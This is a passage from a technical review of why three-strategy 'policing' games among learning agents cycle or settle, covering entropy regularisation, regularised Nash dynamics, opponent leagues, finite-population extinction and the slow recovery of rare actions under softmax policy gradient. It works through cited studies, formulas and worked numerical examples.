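With a gain of 1, a loss of 2 and τ = 0.05, each stay near a corner lasts about 14 units of time, and an action's probability falls as low as about two in a billion. Halving τ doubles the length of the stay and squares the lowest probability. The swings are bounded, but the policy can come so close to a corner that training would almost never sample the other actions.

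Random mutation, the inflow of new strategies considered earlier, prevents this more effectively. Mobilia's threshold for an inflow ε of each strategy is (l − g)/18, so an entropy weight of τ damps as much as an inflow of τ/3 near the mixture. The two differ near a corner because an inflow adds the same amount however rare a strategy has become, whereas the entropy term multiplies the bonus by the strategy's share. An inflow of 0.0167, which matches τ = 0.05 near the mixture, would keep every share above roughly 0.8 per cent.

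The routes that mutations take can also matter. For patterns that leave the mixture at equal thirds, Toupo and Strogatz found that the threshold is (l − g) divided by three times the number of routes, with the gain fixed at 1, so the total amount of switching is what matters. But when agents switch only against the direction of the cycle, such as from paper to rock, a high enough rate drives the third strategy extinct. In a policing game, a developer who kept turning exploiters into cooperators could similarly cause enforcers to die out, leaving a stable mixture of the other two.

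*Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (2024) tests a learning rule with a built-in mutation term. The rule converges in rock-paper-scissors games with three, five and nine strategies, and it settles closer to the equilibrium when mutation is weaker. When losses exceed gains, however, mutation below a certain strength does not stabilise the game.

### Where the mixture comes to rest

In the symmetric game, the entropy reward leaves the resting point at equal thirds. When payoffs are unequal, it moves the resting point to a logit or quantal response equilibrium, where each action's probability is proportional to e^(uᵢ/τ). Actions with higher payoffs are more likely there, but those with lower payoffs remain in use.

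The bounty model shows how large the shift can be. Take its earlier parameters and a bounty of 2, which gave widening swings and a mixture with 11.8 per cent exploiters. If y and z are the shares of exploiters and enforcers at the resting point, the entropy weight needed for stability is

τ > (f − r + k) y z/2,

or about 0.025 in this case. At τ = 0.05, the policy settles with 10.6 per cent exploiters, slightly fewer than at the equilibrium. Only at much higher weights does their share move towards a third; at τ = 0.5 it is about 18 per cent. The threshold falls to 0.004 for a bounty of 3. A self-financing bounty thus gives widening swings under the plain replicator equation, but a little entropy regularisation can be enough to stop them.

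Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma prove in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) that this kind of damping can stabilise a logit equilibrium in any game whose payoffs vary smoothly with the strategies' shares. The result doesn't require one side's gain to equal the other's loss, so it covers policing games. Agents at the resting point may earn less than they could by switching strategies, but they show that this gap is at most τ ln n with n strategies. At τ = 0.05 and three strategies, the bound is 0.055, and the actual gap in the bounty example is about 0.016.

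Lowering τ reduces the bound but can make the resting point unstable. A developer who starts with strong entropy regularisation and gradually removes it could therefore see a settled mixture begin to cycle late in training.

Entropy regularisation also can't create a missing step of the cycle. With no bounty and τ = 0.1, a policy that almost always exploits continues to do so, cooperating in about one encounter in 20,000 and enforcing even less often.

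### Staying close to a reference policy

Training can replace the reward for variety with a penalty for departing from a chosen reference policy. If the reference gives action i probability mᵢ, the bonus becomes −τ ln(xᵢ/mᵢ), and the resting probabilities are proportional to mᵢe^(uᵢ/τ). The entropy reward is the special case in which the reference gives every action the same probability.

A reference that favours enforcement reduces exploitation more than one that merely avoids exploitation, because the exploiters' share depends mainly on the balance between cooperating and enforcing. In the bounty example with τ = 0.05, a reference that exploits only 1 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally between cooperating and enforcing lowers exploitation from 10.6 to just 9.7 per cent, while enforcement falls from 36 to 30 per cent. A reference that enforces ten times as often as it cooperates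 or exploits lowers exploitation to 3.7 per cent.

Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD, is a way to keep the damping without the lasting shift. It is the core of DeepNash, a program that learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, at the level of human experts. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each iteration has three steps:

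1. Change the rewards to penalise departures from the reference policy.
2. Follow the replicator dynamics of the changed game to a fixed point.
3. Make that fixed point the new reference.

If the process settles, the policy matches its reference, so the penalty is zero and all actions in use earn equal payoffs. In the bounty example with τ = 0.05, the exploiters' share rises over successive stages from 10.6 to 11.4 to 11.8 per cent, its value at the unregularised equilibrium. Removing the penalty's distortion slightly increases exploitation.

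Whether the stages converge depends on τ. If the eigenvalues of the original game at the mixture are a ± ib, each completed stage multiplies a small deviation by

τ / √((τ − a)² + b²).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, this factor is below 1 when τ is less than about 2.3. The policy settles within each stage when τ is above 1/6. At τ = 0.2, each stage leaves 23 per cent of the deviation. The calculation covers only small deviations in a game with three fixed strategies. The evidence that the process approaches an equilibrium in Stratego is empirical.

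Magnetic mirror descent combines the two stages of learning in one update. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method, which chooses the next policy π to maximise

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

Here q(A) is the estimated value of an action A drawn from π, ρ is a reference policy called the magnet, πₜ is the current policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first penalty pulls the policy towards the magnet, and the second limits the step size. When the magnet gives all actions equal probability, α plays the role of τ.

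Sokota and colleagues prove that the method converges linearly to a quantal response equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, meaning the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The guarantee applies to the current policy, so the developer doesn't need to average policies over the whole run.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that ordinary policy gradient methods contain much the same ingredients as magnetic mirror descent. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, raises expected reward, can include an entropy bonus and limits the size of each update. They suspected that PPO had performed poorly in earlier comparisons because researchers had not tuned it properly. In particular, the settings that worked for magnetic mirror descent used more entropy regularisation than is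 usual in single-agent training.

They tested this in five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see all of each other's moves. They measured exploitability, which is how much a player loses on average to an opponent who responds perfectly. Across 7,000 training runs and 350 combinations of settings, R-NaD and three methods designed for such games did not outperform PPO, magnetic mirror descent and another policy-gradient method.

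This result weakens the argument that agents trained by policy gradients must cycle, at least when developers regularise and tune them well. It doesn't show that entropy alone is responsible, because the successful methods also limit the size of each policy update. All five games were zero-sum, so low exploitability in them is weak evidence about whether agents would keep policing a shared resource.

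Theory is beginning to support these results. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) prove in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a policy-gradient method in self-play reaches a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The guarantee covers the best policy produced during training, which may not be the last one.

### Training against past opponents

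A developer can also keep old agents and train new ones against them. In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of that average approaches zero, although the newest policy may keep changing.

Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, compared two ways of training neural networks to play rock-paper-scissors. Under self-play, their policy cycled indefinitely. When they trained six policies in sequence, each against the average of its predecessors, the first two played pure rock and pure paper, and the later ones moved towards the equilibrium.

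Training against a complete record of past opponents can fail to bring the mixture to rest when losses exceed gains. The average of past policies then keeps moving towards the best response to that average without settling, as under the best-reply dynamics described earlier. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, exploiters' share of the average keeps swinging between 14 and 57 per cent.

Limited memory doesn't always bring the mixture to rest either. In *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper* (2015), agents use a finite memory of past interactions to predict their opponents. At a critical memory length, the equilibrium loses its stability and regular cycles appear.

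Much larger collections of opponents have worked well in competitive games. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of close to a thousand agents, according to Liu and colleagues. Its developers used the term "exploiters" for agents whose task was to find weaknesses in the others, not for free riders.

### Why enough opponents can cover the cycles

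In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation for why such leagues succeed. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. There are few cycles among the very worst and very best strategies and many in between. They prove, for example, that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

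A game's strategies can be divided into clusters. The first contains every strategy used in an equilibrium of the whole game. The second contains those used in an equilibrium of the game played with only the remaining strategies, and so on until none are left. If a training population includes every strategy in one cluster, any new strategy that beats all of them must belong to a better cluster. Training that adds only such strategies therefore has to move to a better cluster instead of cycling within the same one.

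To test the idea, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents per game and trained populations of different sizes. At each step, the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced its oldest member. Small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost all the real games tested. In the Disc game, a purely cyclic artificial game, no population size prevented cycling.

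Human play shows a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) analysed records of over one billion chess games and found the most cycles at intermediate ratings, between about 1300 and 1700.

A policing game with only three strategies resembles the Disc game more than chess, because no strategy beats the other two. A large league would help if training could discover a better strategy, such as contributing only when an agent sees that enforcement exists. Even then, "better" is harder to define when agents can gain together, because an agent might score well against old cooperators by exploiting them.

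Training against a fixed set of opponents avoids some of this difficulty. In the bounty example with a bounty of 2, an agent that meets equal numbers of cooperators, exploiters and enforcers earns about 0.37 more per encounter by enforcing than by cooperating or exploiting. If the developer never changed the set, every new agent would learn to enforce. The cycle could start again once those agents began training against one another.

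### A longer history in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested opponent histories with programs written by a language model. The programs compete in Core War, a game in which they fight for control of a simulated computer by trying to make each other crash. In every round, the language model repeatedly modified programs to find one that did well against the winners of recent rounds. That program then joined the history, and its code never changed again.

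The experiment compared history lengths using 96 runs that started from different human-written programs. A cycle was any set of three winners in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. Extending the history from one opponent to ten reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent.

This is direct evidence that a longer history can reduce cycling among AI-written programs. Part of the reduction follows from the training goal, because a program that beats each of its predecessors can't form a cycle with any two of them. The result therefore depends on Core War having programs that do well against many opponents at once. None of the three basic policing strategies beats both of the others.

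The programs' behaviour converged weakly across runs, but their code did not converge. Kumar and colleagues estimate that complete convergence in behaviour would take an exponential number of rounds. They also note that each new opponent matters less as the history grows, so some slowing is built into the method.

### Anticipating the opponent's learning step

Another approach is for an agent to take into account that its opponent is about to learn too, whereas plain policy gradient treats the opponent's policy as fixed during an update. The best-known method of this kind is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness).

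Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Policy Optimization*, give the formula for zero-sum games. Let V be the first player's expected reward, which the second player tries to lower, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be their parameters. With a step size of α, LOLA's update for the first player is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α (D₁V − α D₁₂V D₂V).

D₁V and D₂V are the gradients of V with respect to each player's parameters, and D₁₂V measures how the first player's gradient changes with the opponent's parameters. Since the opponent is about to move by −αD₂V, the second term corrects the first player's gradient for that move. Plain policy gradient uses only the first term. Prajapat and colleagues' own method continues the series indefinitely, so each player also anticipates the other's anticipation.

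In the earlier game, where one agent tries to raise xy and the other tries to lower it, each plain gradient step of size 0.1 increases their distance from equilibrium by 0.5 per cent. With LOLA's correction, each step reduces that distance by about 0.5 per cent.

### Outside zero-sum games

Most of the convergence guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy does as well as possible against a perfect opponent. Policing games can have several equilibria with very different amounts of cooperation, so agents that stop cycling could still settle into one with little cooperation.

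*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) compared several methods on games including three-action rock-paper-scissors and the stag hunt, where two players do best if both cooperate but each is safer acting alone. Optimistic gradient descent, which uses the latest change in the gradient to predict the next, came very close to equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. In the stag hunt, its average final probability of cooperating was only 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.49, evidently because some runs ended in cooperation and others in the worse equilibrium.

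Shi and colleagues' own method scores each agent partly against a "marker", an older agent that stays in place until new ones meet certain criteria. The method approached equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors and reached cooperation probabilities of at least 0.99 in the stag hunt. The same evolutionary algorithm without a marker did equally well in the stag hunt but moved away from equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, so the marker's clearest benefit was stopping the cycle. The accompanying theory covers only strictly competitive games.

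Garrido-Merchán points out that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is safer when others may deviate, over the one with the highest payoffs. Random exploration could therefore make exploitation more likely in a game where universal exploitation and widespread retaliation are both stable.

If the mixture includes enforcers who are rewarded for policing only when they catch exploiters, some exploitation has to continue even at a desirable resting point. In the bounty model with a bounty of 2, exploitation still occurs in about one encounter in ten. Better convergence alone won't reduce that rate, so a developer who wants less exploitation has to change the payoffs or the reference policy.

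Finally, agents in a finite pool may never settle completely. Mobilia shows that chance events in a finite population can sustain large, irregular oscillations around a mixture that is stable in the infinite-population equations. Each random disturbance dies away, but new ones restart the cycling. Near the mixture, halving the damping rate roughly doubles the variance of these oscillations, so the strategies' shares would still fluctuate widely if the entropy weight were only just above the threshold.

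## The view that the cycle stops because a strategy is lost or frozen out

If damping is too weak to steady the mix of strategies, the swings can widen forever under the replicator equation. In a real pool of agents, though, widening swings may end the cycle, because copying can't bring back a strategy that no agent still uses. In a policy trained by gradients, an action can become so improbable that training hardly ever tries it. Either way, one strategy stays in place. The results on extinction come from physics and ecology, and those on improbable actions come from reinforcement learning. Nobody has combined them into an argument about policing.

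May and Leonard raised the problem when they described the widening swings in 1975. Barendregt and Thomas (2021), in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, quote them calling the behaviour "nonsense" for animals, because a species can't have fewer than one member and two of the three would die out after a few cycles. Barendregt and Thomas simulated two finite versions of the model in which a species living alone would number about 30 animals. Two of the three species soon died out in both versions.

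### How long all three strategies last

*Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2006) models a population whose members meet in random pairs. When one individual's strategy beats the other's, the loser may switch to it. All three strategies win at the same rate, so in an infinite population their shares would follow a closed orbit, repeating the same cycle indefinitely. In a finite population, every random switch moves the shares to a slightly different orbit, and nothing pulls them back. The shares drift until one strategy disappears, and then one of the remaining two displaces the other.

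The first loss takes about 0.62N units of time on average. With 300 agents that is 186 units, or about 17 turns around the mixture. The probability that a strategy has disappeared by time t depends only on t/N, and is approximately

1 − (1 + z)e^(−z), where z = 3.2 t/N.

This gives 48 per cent at t = N/2, 83 per cent at t = N and 99 per cent at t = 2N.

The first strategy takes much longer to disappear when the mixture attracts the population. *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (2010) reports simulations of three copying rules in which, under this condition, the time to the first loss grew exponentially with N. Chance therefore poses little threat to a stable mixture in a large pool. It matters more in small pools. According to research that Topaz reviews, below a critical population size, random changes push the population towards the edges even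 though the mixture attracts it.

When the swings widen, a larger population delays the loss of a strategy only slightly. Each stay near a corner lasts a fixed multiple of the stay one round earlier, so the latest stays make up most of the time elapsed. The logarithm of the smallest share reached so far therefore falls roughly in proportion to time, and it reaches ln(1/N), the level for a single agent in a population of N, after a time proportional to ln N. Szolnoki and colleagues report a time of order N for a family of models with heteroclinic cycles, but Topaz's simulations, described below, fit a time proportional to ln N. In the earlier example with gains of 1 and losses of 2, enforcers fell to one in 10,000 during a single stay near the cooperator corner, so a pool of 300 agents would have lost them before completing a round.

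### Which strategy is left

Once a strategy disappears, the one it used to displace eventually takes over. If enforcers disappear first, exploiters take over. If cooperators go first, enforcers do, and if exploiters go first, cooperators do. A developer would therefore care a good deal about which strategy disappears first.

*Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2008) examined the same kind of population with unequal winning rates. Its model matches the earlier bounty model at a bounty of 3.3, where the population follows closed orbits. At that bounty, enforcers displace exploiters at a rate of 1.8, exploiters displace cooperators at 1, and cooperators displace enforcers at 0.2.

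With only three agents, one of each type, the first switch determines which strategy survives. There is a 60 per cent chance that the enforcer converts the exploiter, in which case the cooperator displaces the two enforcers and cooperation survives. There is a 33 per cent chance that the exploiter converts the cooperator, in which case enforcement survives. Exploitation survives in the remaining 7 per cent of cases. In populations this small, the strategy that takes part in the fewest conversions is the most likely to survive.

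In populations above about 100, the strategy with the lowest winning rate is usually the one that survives, and in very large populations it almost always is. When cooperators have the lowest rate, they displace enforcers slowly, so enforcers stay numerous enough to keep exploiters rare, and exploiters are the only threat to cooperators. Berr and colleagues point out that the rule fits the laboratory experiment with three mixed strains of *E. coli*, where the strain with the lowest winning rate survived. If all three rates are equal, each strategy has a one-in-three chance of surviving. *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2017) notes that the rule fails when there are more than three strategies.

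Developers who train a handful of agents and keep the best have very small populations. For 12 runs, 0.62N is about seven units of time, less than one turn around the mixture. This figure is only a rough guide because the formula is an approximation for large populations, but keeping the top scorers also removes strategies faster than copying in random pairs. A developer who keeps two runs out of eight can retain at most two strategies. Runs that use the same strategy tend to score alike, so both may well use whichever strategy was winning when they were selected. Repeating the experiment with the same payoffs could leave a different survivor.

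### Defenders, disruptors and a public that penalises defenders

The November 2026 version of Topaz's paper contains the most detailed study of such losses in a game with enforcers. His defenders of democratic norms correspond to enforcers, and his norm-breakers, called disruptors, correspond to exploiters. The third strategy, the non-punishing public, leaves disruptors alone, as a second-order free rider would, but also penalises the defenders who confront them. In the computing pool, this would be an agent that ignores exploiters but restricts the access of any agent whose inspections slow its work.

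Topaz draws on survey experiments as evidence of the public's tolerance. Hypothetical candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percentage points of the vote overall, but only 3.5 in the most realistic scenarios. Other studies found that some confrontational tactics reduced support. The model assumes that the same people show both tendencies, but nobody has tested this.

He analyses two sets of payoff assumptions. In the exploitation regime, defenders displace disruptors, the public displaces defenders, and disruptors displace the public. His simulations use these invasion rates:

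| | among defenders | among the public | among disruptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| defenders | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| public | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| disruptors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The losses multiply to 3 and the gains to 0.5, so in an infinite population each stay near a corner would last six times as long as the stay one round earlier.

In the accommodation regime, the public can also spread among disruptors, so the two can live together without defenders. Let p be the public's growth rate among disruptors and q the disruptors' growth rate among the public. Without defenders, the public settles at a share of p/(p + q), and both groups earn pq/(p + q). Now add a few defenders, who would grow at rate b among disruptors alone and decline at rate a among the public alone. They earn (bq − ap)/(p + q), which is more than the other two groups only if

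p < bq/(a + q).

At or above this threshold, defenders vanish from any starting mixture. The threshold is always lower than b. Defenders can therefore die out even though they beat disruptors head-to-head, and by a larger margin than the public does.

With a, b and q all equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5. At p = 0.7, defenders vanish and leave 41 per cent public and 59 per cent disruptors. At p = 0.3, all three groups coexist, with 8 per cent defenders, 33 per cent public and 59 per cent disruptors. Without the defenders, disruptors would make up 77 per cent of the population.

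Topaz then simulated finite populations in the exploitation regime. At each step, a random individual compared itself with another and copied it with a probability that rose with the difference in their payoffs. All runs started near the mixture. He counted a resurgence whenever disruptors rose above half the population after falling below a tenth.

| | 1,000 individuals | 100,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|
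| median time to the first loss | 28 | 66 |
| runs in which the public disappeared first | 74% | 89% |
| runs in which defenders took over | 73% | 89% |

A population a hundred times larger thus lasted only slightly more than twice as long. With 1,000 individuals, 77 per cent of runs had at most one resurgence. With 100,000, the median number of resurgences was two.

Resurgences continued in a second set of simulations, where individuals sometimes adopted a random strategy instead of copying. In a population of 1,000, one occurred about every 14 units of time when 1 per cent of updates were random, every 24 units at 0.1 per cent, every 92 at 0.01 per cent and every 519 at 0.001 per cent. In populations of at least 1,000, disruptors held a majority between 19 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the population size and the rate of random adoption.

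Topaz cautions that these results come from a single set of payoffs. He also notes that a finite population with random adoption eventually returns to every state, whatever its payoffs, so an operator who saw exploitation return could not conclude from that return alone that the three strategies formed a cycle.

The public disappears early because, near the disruptors' corner, it declines six times as fast as defenders grow, so it becomes extremely rare before defenders end the stay. By the same reasoning, the bounty model with a bounty of 2 can lose its exploiters instead. If cooperators fall to 1 per cent during a stay among exploiters, they take a long time to recover among enforcers, whom they displace at a rate of only 0.2. Exploiters decline among enforcers at a rate of 1.8, so their share is around 10⁻¹⁸ by the time cooperators have recovered. In a finite pool, exploiters would be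 gone and cooperators would replace the enforcers. With no enforcers left, a single exploiter introduced later could take over the pool.

### Why a policy gets stuck near a corner

Gradient training can stall without losing anything. Under exponential weights, the score yᵢ of each action rises at a rate equal to its payoff uᵢ, which produces the replicator equation. Policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on the expected reward ū. Under softmax, a small increase in yᵢ raises the action's own probability by xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) times that increase and lowers each other probability by xᵢxⱼ times it. With the other agents' behaviour held fixed, the effect on expected reward is therefore

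xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)uᵢ − Σ xᵢxⱼuⱼ = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where the sum runs over the other actions. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general formula, which also includes how often the agent visits each situation. Compared with exponential weights, the update contains an extra factor of xᵢ, so the score of an action that the agent almost never takes hardly changes.

Take two actions, and let x be the probability of the better one, which earns g more than the other. Its score rises at the rate g x(1 − x), and the other's falls at the same rate. The gap between them therefore grows at 2g x(1 − x). Under softmax, x changes at x(1 − x) times the rate at which the gap grows, so

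x′ = 2g x²(1 − x)².

The replicator equation gives x′ = g x(1 − x), where x is the probability of the better action. When x is small, it takes the same time to double from any starting level, but under policy gradient the doubling time is twice as long each time the starting level halves. The table shows how long the better action takes to reach a probability of one half when g = 1.

| starting probability | replicator equation | softmax policy gradient |
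|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 14 | 500,000 |

A third action can make matters worse. Near a corner, let s be the probability of the action that should take over, with gain g, and v the probability of an action that is losing ground, with loss l. To a good approximation,

s′ = s(2gs − lv),  v′ = v(gs − 2lv).

If lv exceeds 2gs, the better action at first becomes less probable, because training lowers the score of the losing action and raises that of the dominant one, which then gains probability from the other two. Suppose a policy nearly always exploits, enforces in 0.1 per cent of encounters and cooperates in 1 per cent, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. The probability of enforcing first drops to about 0.03 per cent, and enforcement takes about 3,800 units of time to become common, compared with about 500 if the policy never cooperated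 and about 7 under the replicator equation.

Mei and Osband call this mechanism self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026). The delays also appear in experiments with a single agent and fixed rewards. In a simulation from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a badly chosen starting policy stayed near an inferior corner for about eight million updates. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task in which the score of the best action keeps falling during a long initial stage. In a cyclic game the problem would recur at every corner, because the policy has to abandon what it has just learned. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) argues that such updates generally take too long to unlearn past steps.

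The extra factor also slows the approach to a corner, which weakens the argument that a cycle freezes itself. With two actions and a loss of 2, the worse action takes about 250,000 units of time to fall to one in a million under softmax policy gradient, compared with about 7 under the replicator equation. A policy that starts near the mixture would therefore reach such extreme probabilities only slowly. Freezing is more likely when earlier training, such as imitation of examples that never include enforcement, has already made an action extremely rare.

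### Removing the extra factor

The slowdown depends on the learning rule. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, proposed a change to a single line of the policy-gradient algorithm. Standard training adjusts the network's parameters θ by following the gradient of the action probabilities. Their method follows the gradient of the scores themselves:

θ ← θ + η Σ ∇yᵢ (qᵢ − v).

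Here qᵢ is the estimated value of action i, v is the policy's average value, η is the step size and ∇yᵢ is the gradient of the score yᵢ with respect to the parameters. Because the update bypasses softmax, the factor xᵢ disappears. If each score is a separate parameter and there is only one situation, the method is identical to exponential weights. A rare action then recovers at the speed the replicator equation predicts.

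Hennes and colleagues use matching pennies to demonstrate the problem. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner has a third option that always loses. Regret stayed constant under exponential weights, but under softmax policy gradient it grew in proportion to the number of rounds, because the learner had almost stopped playing tails by the time the opponent switched.

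Earlier work had found a closer resemblance between policy gradients and the replicator equation. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, plotted the learning paths of related rules in ordinary matching pennies, whose equilibrium lies exactly in the middle, and noted that the paths looked similar to replicator dynamics. Hennes and colleagues used a biased rock-paper-scissors in which the equilibrium strategy is to play paper 60 per cent of the time. The speeds of the replicator equation and softmax policy gradient differed most near the corners, and the time average approached the equilibrium under the replicator equation but not under softmax policy gradient.

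They also changed the payoffs every 1,000 updates, moving the equilibrium from near a corner to the centre and back. Their method got closer to equilibrium in each phase, whereas softmax policy gradient stopped improving. In two small poker games and a bidding game, they trained neural networks from 40 random starting points and reversed all rewards at intervals. Their method again adapted faster and finished closer to equilibrium. Both methods used regularisation in these tests, so the results concern how fast agents adapt and don't show that their method would make a policing game settle.

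The method needs an estimate of what every action would earn, including actions the agent rarely takes. If enforcement has been absent from training for a long time, the network may estimate its value badly. Scores can also grow without limit, so Hennes and colleagues block any update that would take a score outside a chosen range. This sets a minimum probability for every action. For example, if the scores of three actions must stay between −3 and 3, no action's probability can fall below about 0.12 per cent.

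Mei and Osband's alternative keeps the usual gradient but weights each term by how good and how unexpected the action is. They prove that, for choices among actions with fixed rewards, the time to leave a corner grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio, as it does under the replicator equation. A counterexample shows that the theory does not fully extend to networks whose parameters affect many situations, but in their image-classification test such a network still recovered faster than under ordinary policy gradient.

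Both changes make a strategy less likely to be frozen out. In a game with widening swings, they also remove an obstacle to the cycle, so a developer who adopts either one to help agents adapt could find that the policy starts cycling again.

### How lost strategies return

The main reply to this view is that most training keeps some source of variety. Even a small one can restart the cycle, as Topaz's simulations show. Barendregt and Thomas calculated how long the restart takes in a model of three groups of nerve cells that switch one another off. Each group has Ω cells, and inactive cells switch on spontaneously at a rate of μ/τ. If both Ω and μ are small, the system waits at each corner for the first cell of the next group to switch on, so a full round takes about

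3τ/(Ωμ)

on average. Applied to a pool of 300 agents in which each agent spontaneously tries the next strategy once in 100,000 units of time, the formula gives a wait of about 333 units at each corner and 1,000 per round. The waits are random, and the length of a round varies by a standard deviation of about 58 per cent of its mean. An operator would see long quiet periods that ended without warning.

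An entropy bonus works better when it starts before the policy gets close to a corner than when it is added after an action has become rare. In plain softmax policy gradient, the extra factor xᵢ also multiplies the bonus. With a gain of 1 and an entropy weight of 0.05, recovery from a probability of one in a million still takes about 300,000 units of time, compared with 500,000 without the bonus.

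Adaptive optimisers can greatly shorten these times. The widely used Adam optimiser divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the recent size of its gradient, so a consistently tiny gradient can still produce steps of normal size. With two separate scores, exact gradients and a step size of 0.001, an action would recover from a probability of one in a million to one half in about 6,900 updates. Recovery could be slower in practice, because gradients are estimated from samples that often contain no enforcement, and because updates from common situations can swamp the small signal from the rare action in a neural network. The figure of 500,000 therefore applies to plain gradient steps and doesn't predict how long a modern training run would stay stuck.

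Forms of training differ in how they let an absent strategy return.

| form of training | how an absent strategy returns |
|---|---|
| copying the best agents in a fixed pool | It can't return. |
| copying combined with gradient steps | A copied agent can relearn it, as fast as the gradient rule allows. |
| self-play with plain softmax policy gradient | It remains possible, but recovery may take longer than the run. |
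| training with a fixed share of random actions | Agents keep trying it at a steady rate. |
| training against saved earlier agents | It returns among the opponents, but the learner still has to try it. |
| regularly adding newly trained agents | It returns if the newcomers start with varied behaviour. |

Adding saved opponents to the training pool can restore the incentive to enforce without bringing enforcement back. If old exploiters rejoin a pool in which enforcing earns a bounty, enforcing becomes worthwhile again, but a policy that enforces once in a million encounters will rarely receive the bounty, so training will rarely reinforce enforcing.

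New model versions are probably the most dependable way for a lost strategy to return among language-model agents. Fresh training data are likely to contain many examples of people sharing work, avoiding it and penalising those who avoid it, so a new version can start with all three behaviours even if the agents it replaces had settled on one. The timing of the next round would then depend more on the developer's release schedule than on the invasion rates.

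## The view that trained policies are not the strategies of the model

The first three views describe three fixed strategies whose shares or probabilities change. A neural network agent may not have a fixed strategy in that sense. It can cooperate with one partner and punish another, and it can change its behaviour during an encounter. A single training update can also alter several of its behaviours at once. The earlier calculations could then be correct but describe a different system. These objections come separately from game theory and machine learning, and nobody has combined them into a case against the model of cooperators, exploiters and enforcers.

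By Garrido-Merchán's standard, a translation between two models is exact if it preserves what every strategy earns, and therefore the solutions. It is only an analogy if the models look alike but the translation depends on an assumption that does not hold in general. Treating other learners as a fixed environment is one such analogy.

### Shares and probabilities

Suppose that half the agents in one population always exploit and the other half always cooperate. In a second population, every agent flips a coin each round to decide whether to exploit or cooperate. An inspector in either population earns 2 when it inspects a partner that is exploiting in that round and loses 1 when the partner is cooperating. If it meets each partner only once, inspecting earns 0.5 on average in both populations, so the share of exploiters and the probability that each agent exploits are interchangeable.

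If each match lasts ten rounds, the inspector can inspect in the first round and keep inspecting only if it catches its partner exploiting. Among fixed types, it earns an average of 0.5 in the first round, and in half its matches it then earns 2 in each of the other nine rounds, for an average of 9.5 per match. Among the coin-flippers, a partner's last move doesn't predict its next one, so the inspector can do no better than inspect every round, which earns an average of 5 per match.

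If the agents flip the coin once per match and keep to the result, the inspector earns 9.5 again. But suppose the inspector also recognises partners from earlier matches. In a second match with a fixed type, it knows from the start whether to inspect, and earns 10 on average. It still earns 9.5 against a partner that has flipped again.

The equivalence also depends on who meets whom. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, note that it fails, even in one-off encounters, when a population has structure, for example when agents meet their own type more often than by chance. Two copies of a pure exploiter always exploit each other, while two agents that each flip a coin to decide whether to exploit do so a quarter of the time. An operator who assigns many copies of one model to the same task creates this kind of structure.

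Under random matching, the equivalence holds again if we define a strategy as a plan for a whole match, or for a whole series of matches when agents recognise each other. A policy that remembers its own moves can carry out such plans because it can pick a role in the first round and stick to it. The relevant share is then the proportion of matches that follow each plan, not the proportion of rounds in which the agent exploits.

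### One policy with several responses

Many policies don't have one role at all. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, describe an agent in a repeated game by two numbers: p, its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated, and q, its probability of cooperating after its partner defected. In a long match against a partner with the numbers p′ and q′, the agent's rate of cooperation approaches

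C = (q + r q′)/(1 − r r′), where r = p − q and r′ = p′ − q′.

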